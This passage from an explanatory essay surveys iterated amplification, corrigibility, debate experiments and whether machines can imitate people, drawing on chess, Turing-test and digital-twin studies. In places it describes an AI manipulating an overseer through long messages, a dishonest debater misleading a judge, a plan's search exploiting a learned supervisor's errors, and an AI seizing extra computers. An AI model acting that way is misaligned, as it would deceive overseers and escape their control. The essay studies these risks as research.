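*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* develops this suspicion. It imagines an engineer who tests a cargo ship on a lake and must guarantee that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The engineer repairs the leaks that the tests reveal, but once the ship passes every test, the engineer needs a theory of how storms differ from the lake. The essay argues that AI researchers have no such theory. A corrigible AI would gladly report its flaws, but it might be no better than the researchers at predicting how it will change after years of learning and self-improvement. The author concludes that the approach is nearly certain to fail, an estimate based on imagining flaws that all the tests would miss.

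There is little experimental evidence either way. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, told the 80,000 Hours Podcast in October 2025 that essentially nobody had tested his idea. The essay also quotes Christiano's later remark that it is usually better to work on getting models to report truthfully what they know, since the main difficulties are probably the same.

### Learning corrigibility in small pieces

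Wei Dai's objection, which won half of the prize money, began with the risk that a powerful AI might manipulate an overseer who reads a long message from it. One defence is to show each person only a small piece of the problem, which leaves less room for manipulation. But Wei Dai argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that people do not understand language or one another in small pieces. A good translator uses years of experience that she can't break down into steps. A model that learns only from tiny, explicit decisions learns something more like the rules in a dictionary and a grammar.

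An overseer that learned in this way would be too literal. If a user asked an assistant to cancel all her meetings because her father had died, a literal assistant might also cancel the meeting with the funeral director. Wei Dai thought the overseer would lack the judgement to balance what users want, need and should have, and corrigibility seems to require this judgement.

For translation, Christiano answered that an amplified system could learn from outside sources, including human experts, if it had a good policy for using them. Wei Dai replied that the same problem would then apply to the experts. The system might corrupt experts who dealt with large pieces and then learn from their corrupted judgements, but it would miss what it needed if they dealt only with small ones. He also questioned what amplification would add if the system relied mostly on ordinary machine learning, and concluded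 that he saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely. His argument is damaging because it implies a conflict between two of the scheme's safety requirements, since smaller pieces protect the overseer but make it worse at overseeing.

### The odds

In the comments on the FAQ, Christiano compared his goal to writing a cryptography library. The first versions need a lot of repair, but eventually the library works, and as computers get faster its users only have to lengthen the keys. Yudkowsky expected alignment to need much more new work and thought that complicated recursive schemes would not be stable within six months. He cited the trouble with generative adversarial networks as an example. Christiano answered that, by Goodfellow's account, the networks had worked on the night Goodfellow thought of them, and that their later instability was about what one would expect on paper.

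Christiano put the chance that alignment scales well at more than 1/3, and he read Yudkowsky as more than 90 per cent confident that it does not. These figures are closer than the tone of the argument suggests, since both are consistent with thinking that alignment probably does not scale well. Christiano said that even if he completely agreed with Yudkowsky on this point, he would not be close to MIRI's public position. In that case he would look for institutions able to support continual repair work, which already interested him.

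### Imitation or approval

Christiano and Ought, an organisation that ran experiments on splitting up tasks, later moved from imitation-based to approval-based amplification. A commenter on Hubinger's overview summarised the reasons from an email discussion with Christiano, Hubinger and the researcher William Saunders. Christiano saw a serious problem with imitation when amplification makes the overseer too capable for the trained model to copy.

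Suppose the amplified system answers mathematical questions with long, correct proofs, and the model is too small to find them. If the model imitates the system as closely as it can, it may write something that looks like a proof but contains a false step. A short partial result, or an admission that it can't solve the problem, would be more useful, but the amplified system never writes either. The block-stacking robot had the same problem. An approval-trained model can do better because the overseer can rate a partial result higher than a false proof.

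The commenter suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, then make them gradually harder and go back a step whenever the model stopped learning. This is close to meeting halfway, with the amplified system in Hugh's role. No one replied to the suggestion. Saunders thought that experiments with people were easier with approval-based training, partly because they needed smaller trees of questions, but he leaned towards imitation wherever it was practical.

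However, approval still requires an accurate imitator. As *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* explains, an AI may have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, far more than any person could rate, so a learned model of the supervisor has to rate most of them. The AI's search may exploit that model's errors. Even an accurate model would be limited to the supervisor's knowledge, so it could not judge a plan that depends on physics the supervisor has never heard of.

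## Why the first trustworthy agent looked far off in 2018

Imitation and approval training both need a model that can interpret an ordinary question and roughly predict how people would respond to it, and nobody had one in 2018. Christiano's supporters could therefore discuss the first agent only as a hypothetical, and researchers who wanted to test the rest of the scheme had to do so without it.

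### The Wikipedia assistant

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes a hypothetical question-answering system trained on all of Wikipedia. The system would learn detailed models of how the world works and combine what it knows to answer new questions about social interactions or physical things. Zhu compared it to Wolfram|Alpha, a website that computes answers to factual questions, "but much better", and called it something like a "proto-AGI", an early form of artificial general intelligence.

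The assistant would have to reason as well as look things up. Wikipedia has articles on elephants and on suspension bridges, but probably none on how many elephants can safely cross a particular bridge at once. To answer that, the assistant would have to find the weights and the load limit, and also realise that a frightened herd doesn't spread out evenly along the deck.

The first agent, A[0], would also have to be what Zhu calls a universal reasoner, able to carry out any computation if it reflects for long enough. Christiano thought that chimpanzees fall below this threshold and that most people above a certain level of intelligence pass it. If A[0] fell below it, a team of its copies might never get past some fixed limit, however many copies were added.

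A[0] also could not be too capable. Zhu planned to restrict the assistant, for example by limiting how long it could reflect on each question, until its overseer would recognise anything dangerous it could do. Developers would then train the restricted assistant to be corrigible and start the loop with it. This standard is much lower than exact imitation, and Zhu didn't mind if the assistant got many details of human values wrong, but it would still need common sense about almost any subject. The FAQ describes the agenda as a whole as "Not very close" to completion, partly because oversight and reliability were still unsolved problems.

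### The language models of that year

OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, three months after Yudkowsky wrote his critique and three weeks before Zhu's FAQ. It had 117 million adjustable numbers and learned to predict the next word or word fragment in about 7,000 unpublished books. The researchers then trained it further on labelled examples of each task. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It scored 59 per cent on English exams for Chinese schoolchildren, which offered four answers per question.

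In October, three months after the FAQ, Google followed with BERT, which was trained to fill in hidden words in books and English Wikipedia. One of its tests was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. BERT scored 93.2 on a measure of how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones, slightly above the human score of 91.2.

BERT was still nothing like Zhu's assistant. To answer a question, it had to be given the right paragraph, and it could only mark where the answer began and ended. It could not answer in its own words, ask what the questioner meant, or split a question into smaller ones. GPT could write new text, but like BERT it generally needed further training on labelled examples to do a new task well. H's helpers have to deal with any subquestion H thinks of, so nobody can prepare a training set for each kind.

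Machine learning had also barely touched the kind of thinking a person does when they spend a day on a hard question. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) studied judgements that people reach slowly, by analysing, gathering information and talking to collaborators, as in medical advice or a criminal trial. In the project's slides, Evans and colleagues said that deep learning had made a lot of progress on things people find easy, such as recognising objects, but little on deliberation.

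A direct attempt to imitate H's part of the work came in 2019. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes two small projects with GPT-2, the successor to GPT. In one, the model split questions such as which role a certain actress plays in *Finding Nemo*, sent the pieces to Google, and put the results together. It answered about 30 per cent correctly. In the other, it learned from people how to break down estimates. To find the number of cells in a tiny frog, for instance, one divides the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. The model's steps matched the human ones 15 per cent of the time on questions held back from training, and only after the researchers had put the data into a rigid format. (Some of the mismatches may have been sensible steps that the person didn't happen to take.)

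Ought called these results weak evidence that the approach was promising. It also tried to estimate how much more data the models would need. As in earlier work on other tasks, each halving of the error measure required multiplying the amount of data by a constant, k. If k were 10, cutting the error measure to an eighth would take a thousand times as many examples.

### Amplification without language

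Christiano and colleagues' experiments, published in October 2018, needed no language model because the tasks contained no natural language. OpenAI explained that tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype and that using a real person "introduces complications", so the researchers replaced H with a script. Each of the five tasks has a fast direct solution, but the researchers pretended not to know it and gave the script only the instructions for taking one step.

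| Task | Question | How the script splits it | Calls to the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does item x end up after k identical shuffles? | Ask about half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of variable x? | Look up its definition and evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Put 0, then 1, in the first open place and add the results | 10,000 |
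| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing x? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first point on the path, ask the distance from there and add 1 | 24,000 |

To find where 13 shuffles take an item x, the script first asks the agent, X, where x is after six shuffles and gets the answer y. It then asks where y is after six more and gets z. Finally, it asks where one shuffle takes z. The experimenters' program always answers this last, "primitive" question correctly.

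Four processes ran at once. The script answered a sample of questions with X's help, and the program recorded the script's decisions. A second model, H', learned to predict those decisions. H' took the script's place and answered many more questions with X's help, and X trained on the resulting pairs of questions and answers. H' had to keep learning throughout because X gave it new kinds of subanswers as it improved. The problems started at size 8 and grew one step towards 64 each time X predicted at least 85 per cent of the answers in its training data.

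X learned all five tasks, using about twice as much computation per question as a model trained on the correct answers. X was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it was learning from. The amplified system was a little less accurate at each level of difficulty than X was at the level below, because it needed several of X's answers to be right. If X is right 99 per cent of the time and the script needs two of its answers, both are right about 98 per cent of the time. These losses did not stop X from learning the tasks, presumably because it could become nearly perfect on easy questions before the harder ones depended on them.

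The experiment therefore did contain an imitator, H', and most of X's training data came through it. But the script that H' imitated was very easy to model. It followed a few fixed rules, and its sentences were two to eight symbols long, from a vocabulary of 10 to 30. Christiano and colleagues expected that modelling H on a realistic task would take far more examples and might require "a high-quality language model", which is roughly what A[0] was meant to be in the FAQ. They also wrote that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

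### People in place of machines

Researchers could study that last question without a machine by having people play the helpers as well. In July 2018, Ought (2018) thought it should already have run such an experiment, and planned one with about five participants. By the end of the year, Ought (2018) had run seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, many of them from OpenAI and MIRI. Most of the questions came from the reading comprehension part of the SAT, an American college entrance test. In most sessions, each participant saw one piece of a problem for 90 seconds, then passed on an answer or more subquestions.

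A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. The 90-second limit also made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. It expected the participants could learn to solve these questions reliably. It tentatively concluded that dividing up thought seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and suspected the experiments had not yet reached the hardest part.

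In a second series, the only imposed structure was a time limit. Each participant worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes and left notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. This is weak evidence against dividing work, because the average puzzle got only about 70 minutes of attention in total, some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone, and strangers sometimes passed on code with bugs.

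In March 2019 Ought switched from asking people to produce answers in pieces to asking them to judge answers in pieces. One reason bears directly on the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano: if an agent can't copy a demonstration exactly, the demonstration doesn't establish which of two inexact copies is better. Someone has to supply a measure of how far each copy is from the demonstration, and the block-stacking robot showed how badly a natural measure can work. A judgement between two answers provides a reward directly.

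In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters of the review. Two experts had read all of it, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and the experts gave competing answers to each. Another judge then chose between those answers in the same way, and this continued until a judge could decide without asking anything. By October, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. One question led to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and it still had no answer after more than two months. Participants also made careless mistakes that let the dishonest expert win, so Ought began giving the same piece of work to several people and taking a vote.

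Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI made the general case for such experiments in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They were interested in debate, a variant of iterated amplification in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. They wrote that real debates in natural language were "well beyond the capabilities of present AI systems". Language models have since removed that obstacle, as ESSEC Metalab, a research centre at a French business school, points out. Because whether people are good enough judges is a question about people, Irving and Askell proposed that human debaters stand in for the machines, so that social scientists could start at once.

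Irving and Askell's own trials show why the details matter. In one game, the debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only a single pixel from each debater at the end. The honest debater usually won, but a judge could ruin the game by asking both sides to list as many details as possible in 15 seconds. A human liar can't invent consistent details that fast, though an AI might. In a debate about theoretical computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and chose the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. Letting a judge ask questions throughout fixed this in the next debate. Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring social scientists for it.

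In all these experiments a person plays the first agent, A[0], so the imitation of a person is perfect and premise 1 holds as well as it ever could. The experiments can test premise 2, that a team of good helpers is a good team, and whether the team is useful. They can't show what happens when the helpers are copies with flaws of their own.

### A day at a time

The stand-ins worked for 90 seconds or ten minutes, while each imitated person worked for a day in the version of amplification Yudkowsky had heard. He explained in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that the period was no longer than that because developers could not collect enough labelled examples if each one took a month.

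A hundred people each working 250 eight-hour days provide 25,000 examples if each example lasts a day, about 1,200 if each lasts a month, and 1.2 million if each lasts ten minutes. The scripts in the October experiments had to make between 6,000 and 24,000 decisions for toy problems. The comparison is loose, because a day's work contains many decisions, but it suggests that month-long examples would be far too few. Zhu's safety restriction on how long the assistant reflects also favours short episodes.

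Shorter episodes make it harder for the team to build up understanding. Yudkowsky believed that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things, but the plan didn't include one. He was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for a day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a bottleneck that such a system could not get past, and Yudkowsky named Hessian-free optimisation. "Bottleneck" in this exchange therefore refers to the division of work among short-lived agents. High-fidelity imitation was a separate difficulty, which Yudkowsky called "a pretty huge ask".

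Yudkowsky admitted that the example was slightly obsolete, but he chose it because no everyday comparison conveys it. Gradient descent follows the slope of the error, and in a long, narrow valley it tends to zigzag between the walls. Second derivatives describe how the slope itself changes, so they allow better steps. But a network with a million adjustable numbers has a trillion second derivatives, and the table of them, called the Hessian, is too large to write out. The method instead computes the table's effect on one chosen direction at a time. A second derivative can be explained as acceleration, but Yudkowsky thought that nobody could design with this method, let alone invent it, from comparisons alone. He compared the role of the one-day agents to that of an immortal dog trained to operate a computer.

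Christiano thought developing new algorithms was "way, way beyond the scope of existing ML", so the experiment he suggested could not use that task. Later in the comments, he made a stronger claim about mathematics, that people can divide up anything they can formalise, since one person can hold one line of a derivation and another the next. In his view, intuition only gets to the result faster. He saw that this raises the further problem of how people who shuffle symbols can tell that a hypothesis only makes predictions and isn't pursuing some aim of its own.

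Ought had a small demonstration of both points by the end of 2018. Its programmer Derek Elkins answered questions about how to evaluate two tiny expressions in the lambda calculus, a notation that can express any program. The software stored each step and reused it, and after those two examples it could evaluate every other expression without him. So universality in Zhu's sense can require very little human input. But the stored steps contain no understanding of what a given program is for, and Yudkowsky thought alignment depended on that understanding.

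Yudkowsky also doubted that longer thought always helps. He imagined a network that plays Go somewhat better the longer it runs, up to a point. Developers could train a second network to start where the first one stops and repeat this indefinitely, but with no outside score to learn from, the series would stall at the level the first network converges to. Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting the person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he thought that people, even with little time each, would eventually reach good enough answers.

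### Ten minutes or a week

In the comments, Zhu illustrated the worry about duration with a problem, such as how to upload a human mind to a computer, that seems to need at least a year of a competent scientist's reasoning. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists who each thought for a week, one after another, could really not do as well as one who thought for a year. Zhu agreed that they probably could, but he doubted that a trillion scientists with ten minutes each could. He thought that even ten million scientists with ten minutes each could not replace one scientist with a week, unless they became "human transistors" in a machine that none of them understood.

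His reason was the time it takes to catch up. If each scientist works for L days and spends r of them learning what the others have found, each adds L − r days of new work, and a job of W days needs W/(L − r) scientists in a row. Zhu guessed that catching up might take a day or two. If it takes two days and each scientist works for five, a working year of 250 days takes 84 scientists. If each works for two and a half days, it takes 500. If each works for two days or less, no number of scientists can finish the job, so on these figures Christiano's one-day limit is too short.

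Christiano rejected the formula's assumption that every scientist has to learn everything. For example, a theory might be the only one that meets two conditions, A and B, and one person could be responsible for A and another for B without anyone holding the whole theory. Another commenter doubted that this would work for creative scientific work, where he could imagine a scientist spending the whole week digesting earlier results and then vanishing. Christiano answered that the idea was to spread those results over many agents, and that whether this works was an open question.

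Christiano described two kinds of ability that might be hard to divide among a team. One is solving a problem in a flash of insight. A team could search through many candidate solutions instead, but the search might turn up one that fools whoever evaluates it. He hoped that people could divide the evaluation safely, because checking a solution seemed easier than finding it. The other kind comes from training that has shaped one person's brain, and that person can't convey it in short messages. The team would have to learn the skill again from data. Christiano could accept that, because he had never expected amplification to supply facts about the world. He wanted to know whether people without the training would eventually acquire the skill.

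Christiano and colleagues also argued that dividing a task among copies need not be efficient. If ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one, the next agent can learn from them. If such gains compounded, 25 rounds would improve the agent more than tenfold. This is a fair answer to the overhead Ought measured, but it doesn't help if the improvement in each round shrinks towards zero, as it does for Yudkowsky's Go network.

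Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, summarised the critique as four objections. He was most worried that combining small agents may never produce great ability and that an inexact imitation brings back the problems of reinforcement learning. He had a weak intuition that many important tasks can't easily be divided, but expected experiments to settle the question. He was somewhat optimistic about imitation if people could learn to interpret neural networks well enough to oversee them, and much less so if they also needed techniques such as formal verification, which seemed unlikely to work for large systems.

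### The forecast

In 2018 Christiano wrote that there was a good chance people could learn, with moderate training, to break a task like designing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces without acting like transistors in a computer. If so, he was optimistic about seeing good demonstrations "within something like 1-2 years". He did not expect complete demonstrations for hard tasks. Either machines would do part of the work, which would require better machine learning, or people would answer some subquestions directly and break an answer down further only when somebody challenged it.

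Two years later a reader asked in the same thread whether the demonstrations had materialised. Christiano replied, "I think not." He was happy with the progress on a set of physics questions, which he considered easier than Hessian-free optimisation but subject to basically the same problems, and he said enough success on those would satisfy the spirit of his forecast. But progress had been much slower than he had hoped. This had mostly changed his mind about people, institutions and getting things done, though he allowed that others might draw different lessons. He invited the reader to check again in a year and, if even the easy cases didn't look much better, to treat that as further evidence. A missed deadline for experiments with people is only weak evidence about whether the division is possible, and no evidence about whether machines can imitate a person.

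## Whether machines learned to imitate people before surpassing them

AI systems that could roughly imitate people appeared within about two years of Yudkowsky's critique. The researchers who built them were trying to predict text, and iterated amplification had little influence on their work.

### A by-product of prediction

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was about 1,500 times the size of the first GPT but learned the same way. During training, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and gradient descent adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token the writer used. To produce text, a program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. People wrote nearly all the training text, so a model with accurate probabilities writes roughly as people do.

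This method also makes it easy to compute the score that Taylor and colleagues wanted in 2016, the probability that an imitator gives to a person's answer. For a model that writes one token at a time, that probability is simply a product:

p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Nobody has to build a distinguisher, and the internet supplies examples by the billion.

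However, the model imitates nobody in particular. If h stands for a possible author, an ideal predictor gives a continuation y of a text x the probability

p(y | x) = the sum over all h of p(h | x) × p_h(y | x).

The predictor therefore writes like someone drawn at random from everyone who might have written x. If, given x, the author is equally likely to be British or American, the predictor writes "colour" half the time, and once it has, it should mostly keep to British spelling. A long sample of one person's writing narrows the range of possible authors, but an actual model may still have very little information about that person.

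GPT-3 could also attempt a new task from a description and a few examples, without the further training that GPT and BERT had generally needed.

Christiano thought the progress counted against Yudkowsky. When GPT-3 was still a leading model, he wrote in a discussion with Nate Soares of MIRI that the remark about high-fidelity imitation being a huge ask looked much worse than it had in 2018. He expected inexact imitations to do useful work well before any system was powerful enough to imitate people only as a means to some other end. He added that the matter wasn't settled.

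Soares replied that the remark didn't look much worse to him yet. He thought "being smart" covers tasks of very different difficulty, as image classification does, since even a "very good" classifier cannot pick out a screenshot of the code for a safe superhuman AI. He doubted that an AI could read a large amount of buggy code and find a fix that depended on the whole system until it was close to doing the core work of programming. He said he would be surprised if tools like the programming assistant Copilot improved smoothly until they could write something as complex as Twitter unaided. Christiano complained that nothing seemed able to contradict Soares's view before the end of the world. Soares conceded that he lost credibility to Christiano each day that language models kept improving, but only a little.

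Later events can test one part of Soares's reply, the forecast about programming. Language models have since taken on much longer programming jobs than Copilot could. But developers now also train them with rewards for working code, so their success is poor evidence of what imitation alone would have achieved.

### Chess players and chess engines

Games offer a cleaner test of the Shusaku argument, because people can measure both a program's strength and how closely it matches human play. Chess engines have beaten world champions since 1997. Maia, a project to build a program that makes the move a human would make rather than the best one, dates to 2020, according to BBC Science Focus' *AI has dominated chess for 25 years*.

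Weakening a strong engine doesn't make it play like a human. In Microsoft's *The human side of AI for chess*, researchers limited the engine Stockfish to looking a fixed number of moves ahead and compared its choices with people's. When it looked five moves ahead, it chose the same move as the person only about 35 per cent of the time, whether the person was rated 1100 or a much stronger 1900. They also tried versions of Leela, an engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. According to CSSLab (2020), the Toronto group behind Maia, each version matched people's moves either steadily better or steadily worse as the players' ratings rose, so none captured a particular level of skill.

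The researchers then trained the same kind of network as Leela's on human games. They made nine models, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1999, and trained each on 12 million games. The best model matched a little over half of the human players' moves. A later version, Maia-2, matches about 53 per cent, and the largest version of Maia-3, from 2026, matches 57.1 per cent with 79 million parameters. The tests differed, so the gains are approximate. The design behind Maia-3 also made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, enough to score about 64 per cent against its earlier version. Some of the resulting versions beat Stockfish in tournaments.

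In chess, superhuman play came 23 years before even a fair imitation of ordinary players. Yudkowsky predicted this order, although some of the delay must be due to a lack of interest and a lack of large collections of online games. Chess doesn't support his further claim that the learner has to be superhuman to imitate people. Maia learned to predict amateurs' moves without first learning to beat champions, and the same kind of network becomes an engine or an imitator depending on what it learns from.

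Move matching is also a misleading measure of how exactly a program imitates people, because the program can raise its score by leaving out their mistakes. If 60 per cent of players make the good move in some position and the rest divide equally among four blunders, a model that always makes the good move matches 60 per cent of the players. An exact imitator, which blunders as often as they do, matches only 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 40 per cent.

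An imitator can become stronger than the people it imitates. Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on games by players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at about 1500 when it nearly always chose its most probable move. Players tend to agree on good moves and blunder in different ways, so choosing the most probable move works like taking a vote. The advantage disappeared when the training games came from players rated up to 1500. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2023 essay had predicted that Stockfish would crush a model trained only on human games, because the model would put its effort into predicting what a human champion would do. Another replied that if each game record began with the result, one could write "white wins" at the top and ask for White's moves. That might well help, but it would also make the model a less faithful imitator of ordinary players.

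The standard for imitating Shusaku was that a scholar could not tell the program from him. Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2021) built a model that could perform a similar test in chess. Given 100 games by an unidentified player, it picked that player out of thousands with 98 per cent accuracy. People's styles are evidently distinctive enough for a machine to detect, so an imitator of one player would have to reproduce much more than the habits common to players of similar rating.

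### Passing for a person, and for one in particular

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) tested whether language models can pass for people in general. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges picked the machine 73 per cent of the time when it was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 56 per cent when it was Meta's Llama 3.1, both instructed to act like a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without those instructions, judges picked GPT-4.5 only 36 per cent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

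An exact imitator of the human participants would have won half the time. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of the time, so it was convincing but distinguishable, since a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right that often. Llama won less often and came closer to being indistinguishable to these judges. Yudkowsky's strong, day-long version of the test would also have been much harder to pass.

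Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, predicts what people do in psychology experiments. They fine-tuned a version of Llama on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments written out as text, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training more accurately than the models psychologists had built for that task. Its input includes a participant's earlier choices, so it can adapt somewhat to that person, but the result mainly measures how well it predicts single choices across a population. Predicting a person's next choice from their real history is also easier than acting as that person for a whole session, because each prediction is based on what the person actually did rather than on the model's earlier guesses.

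Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could repeat a list of 256 digits, far more than the seven or so that most people manage. Researchers at Zhejiang University changed the instructions so that the right response was always the same option, but Centaur often kept choosing what participants in the original experiment would have chosen. It seems to have learned statistical patterns in the experiments without always following the instructions. This is a serious defect in an agent that has to answer whatever H asks.

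Digital twins come closer to the imitator that Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed, because each one imitates a particular person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions as each person. On a long social survey, the model's answers matched the participants' about 69 per cent of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers 81 per cent of the time, so the researchers put the model's accuracy at 85 per cent of the participants' own consistency. But a model given only each person's age, gender, race and politics reached 71 per cent on the same measure. Much of the accuracy therefore came from predicting what similar people tend to say.

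Twins do worse at predicting how one person's answers differ from another's. A group that included Tianyi Peng and Olivier Toubia made twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and ran 19 new studies on both the twins and the people. The average correlation between a twin's response and the person's was about 0.2, so the twins accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The twins' responses also varied less than the people's did. Both projects compared answers to questionnaires and short experiments, and neither followed a person and a twin through weeks of work.

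These results settle part of the disagreement. Rough but useful imitators came early, and building them took modest resources and no superintelligent learner. But nobody has built an exact imitator of a person, or shown that a model can stand in for a particular individual over a long period.

### The objection after GPT-3

Yudkowsky did not think GPT-3 had refuted his objection. In November 2021 a commenter imagined Bob, a smart man whom everyone trusts. If people could copy Bob's brain into a computer and run it a million times faster, he would have a million years to think during the last year before somebody else built a dangerous AI. Since nobody can copy a brain, developers might instead train a model to imitate Bob's behaviour. The commenter supposed Yudkowsky would mainly object that a Bob who deserved such trust would be hard to find.

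Yudkowsky replied that the main problem was copying Bob. He said people would not get a copy faithful enough to do the work of an army of Bobs, as Bob would do it, "until many years after the world otherwise ends", and that imperfect copies scaled up to do that much work would kill everyone. The commenter tried again, suggesting that even random copying errors would be a bigger risk than choosing the wrong Bob. Anyone who could make those errors rare enough, the commenter added, could have built general AI more easily, so someone else would already have done it. Yudkowsky said this was closer to his view.

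This repeats the 2018 argument from delay, and the evidence from rough imitators has little bearing on it. Hubinger, who was defending a different scheme in the same discussion, agreed that plain imitation of Bob would not be safe to amplify. He wanted a model that was actually trying to imitate and whose goal concerned only its own outputs, so that it would have no reason to seize more computers to improve its predictions.

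Yudkowsky's 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* addressed a narrower question. He explained in the comments that he was answering people who thought a system that learns to imitate human text could never become smarter than the people who wrote it. Christiano agreed that a perfect predictor would be far more capable than a person, but asked whether actual models do their most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *by* predicting it.

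A model can forecast how a news story will end either directly or by predicting what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the ending. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning, which leads to correct answers for the same reasons it does in people. Christiano thought each method was better in some respects, because models also have information about news stories that people don't. He expected copied reasoning to be more useful for most economically valuable work, and he expected AI to transform the world long before the copying stopped mattering.

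Another reply reached a similar view by arguing that a predictor with limited computing power has to choose what to model. Often the simplest way to predict a person's systematic mistake is to reproduce the process that led to it. Predicting random mistakes would take enormous computation for little gain, so an efficient predictor would mostly leave them uncertain. On this account, a model can predict an engineer largely by reasoning as she does. Language models solve many hard problems better when they write out their reasoning first, which fits Christiano's suggestion. But this doesn't show that their internal reasoning is human, and further training with rewards has weakened the connection. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* observed in 2024 that the question of what a model trained only on human text could do no longer mattered in practice.

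Commenters also argued about long outputs. One thought errors would compound in language models, as Ross and Bagnell had found for other imitators. The commenter presented the AI researcher Yann LeCun's case that each token a model writes may take it a little further from human text. When ChatGPT analysed a chess game, for instance, it might write that someone had captured the queen when nobody had. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the model was then continuing a kind of text it had not been trained on, and its moves became nonsense.

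Another commenter answered that people's prompts are also unlike most of the training text. The model's own output is at least optimised to resemble that text, so a reliable model might make errors less often as it writes. The commenter proposed playing several games in a row against ChatGPT to see whether each was worse than the last. People also make mistakes as they write, then notice and correct them. Current models can do this over long stretches of reasoning, which counts against LeCun's argument in its general form. But a model that stays coherent for a long time can still drift away from the person it is supposed to imitate.

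### Weeks of learning

In 2025 Cole Wyeth proposed a new version of the loop, which alternates between augmenting a trusted agent and distilling the result through imitation. He admitted that nobody could fully carry it out yet, because imitation learning was not faithful enough and the distilled models would not cope well enough with situations unlike those in their training. But he mainly feared AI that could cope with such situations, and he saw no reason why imitation would lag far behind once such AI was possible.

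The researcher Steven Byrnes thought imitation might always lag behind other ways of building AI. If no human had ever played Go, imitation would have been a hopeless way to build a Go program, but AlphaZero could still have learned by playing itself. He accepted that a model can capture a snapshot of what a person knows, but doubted that it could capture how a person comes to understand a new subject over weeks and months.

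Byrnes suggested a test in which AlphaZero trains at chess until its rating reaches 2500, about grandmaster level. An ordinary network is then trained on the full record of AlphaZero's improvement and, with no further changes to its weights, has to continue that improvement to 3500. Byrnes was sure the network would fail, and Wyeth agreed. But Wyeth thought a future imitation learner could succeed if it had the rules of chess and played about as many games as AlphaZero would have needed. The writer Gwern Branwen described how a language model might write out possible moves and their estimated values, look a few moves ahead, and train on its own improved estimates.

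Byrnes objected that something other than imitation would then be changing the model. An agent that learned Pac-Man from people who are always kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if its developers then trained it to maximise its score. The argument for trusting imitators would not cover whatever the agent learned later. Wyeth answered that he wanted an agent that also imitates how people learn, so that it changes over time as they do. Byrnes agreed that this was possible in principle if developers could search a family of learning algorithms that included the person's and find the one that matched. But then he saw no need for the loop, since people could run a million copies of the imitator at a hundred times normal speed. Wyeth doubted that such an imitator would stay faithful for a thousand years. No human has lived that long, so it isn't clear what a faithful imitation would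 do.

Most current AI systems don't keep learning after training. Andrew Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, points out that a language model usually remembers nothing of what someone explained to it in an earlier conversation. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argued that notes would not make up for this. He imagined a model whose training data contained no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and whose users give it the best textbooks and unlimited room for notes. A person could learn the subject this way in weeks or months because her brain changes as she reads. The model computes each token in a fixed number of steps, with the same internal numbers every time, and the later chapters make sense only to someone who already understands the earlier ones. It would understand its own notes no better than the textbook.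 Byrnes predicted that the model could not answer hard questions that went beyond the books, though nobody had run the experiment.

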